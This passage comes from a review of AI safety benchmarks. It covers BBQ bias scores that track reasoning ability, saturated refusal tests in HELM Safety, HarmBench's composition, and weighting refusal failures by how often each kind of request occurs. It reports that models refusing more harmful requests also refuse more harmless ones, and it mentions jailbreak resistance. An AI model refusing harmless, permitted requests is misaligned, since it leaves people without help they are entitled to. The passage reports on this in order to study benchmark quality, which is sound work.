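Their clearest case of a mislabelled test is the accuracy score on BBQ, a bias benchmark. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly, and the scores correlate more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report this accuracy score as their only measure of bias in new commercial models.

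Scores on tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were less closely related to general capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so these tests seem to measure how cautious a model is. Resistance to jailbreaks was also only weakly related to capability in Ren and colleagues' study. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness, the topics of a quarter of the safety papers, therefore have some tests that measure more than general capability. The popular tests for alignment training and scalable oversight, the topics of another 27%, seem to do this less well.

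Even the refusal tests are cruder than they appear from their scores. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined four datasets in HELM Safety, a widely used set of benchmarks. Almost every model passed almost every item on three of them, so those three could no longer distinguish between models. The fourth, HarmBench, still could, but a statistical model that allowed for several kinds of refusal predicted the results much better than one that assumed a single tendency to refuse.

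About a quarter of HarmBench's items are requests for copyrighted text, and the rest are requests for help with things like cybercrime or chemical weapons. Suppose one model refuses all 100 copyright requests and 168 of the 298 others, while another refuses 20 copyright requests and 248 of the others. Both score 67%, but the first refuses 56% of the requests that aren't about copyright and the second refuses 83%.

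Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found similar problems when they reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Four in five tested only for risks that researchers had specified in advance, and nearly as many relied mainly on pass rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) suggests that one reason better tests are hard to build is that safety depends on values and context, whereas a mathematics problem usually has a right answer.

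A pass rate also doesn't account for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how common that request is in real conversations. One older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused similar shares of requests about self-harm (97.8%) and requests for hateful or toxic content (95.1%). But the hateful requests were almost three times as common, so by this measure the model would produce hateful content about six times as often as content about self-harm. The calculation still leaves out how much damage each answer does, and researchers would have to study the people who receive the answers to measure that.
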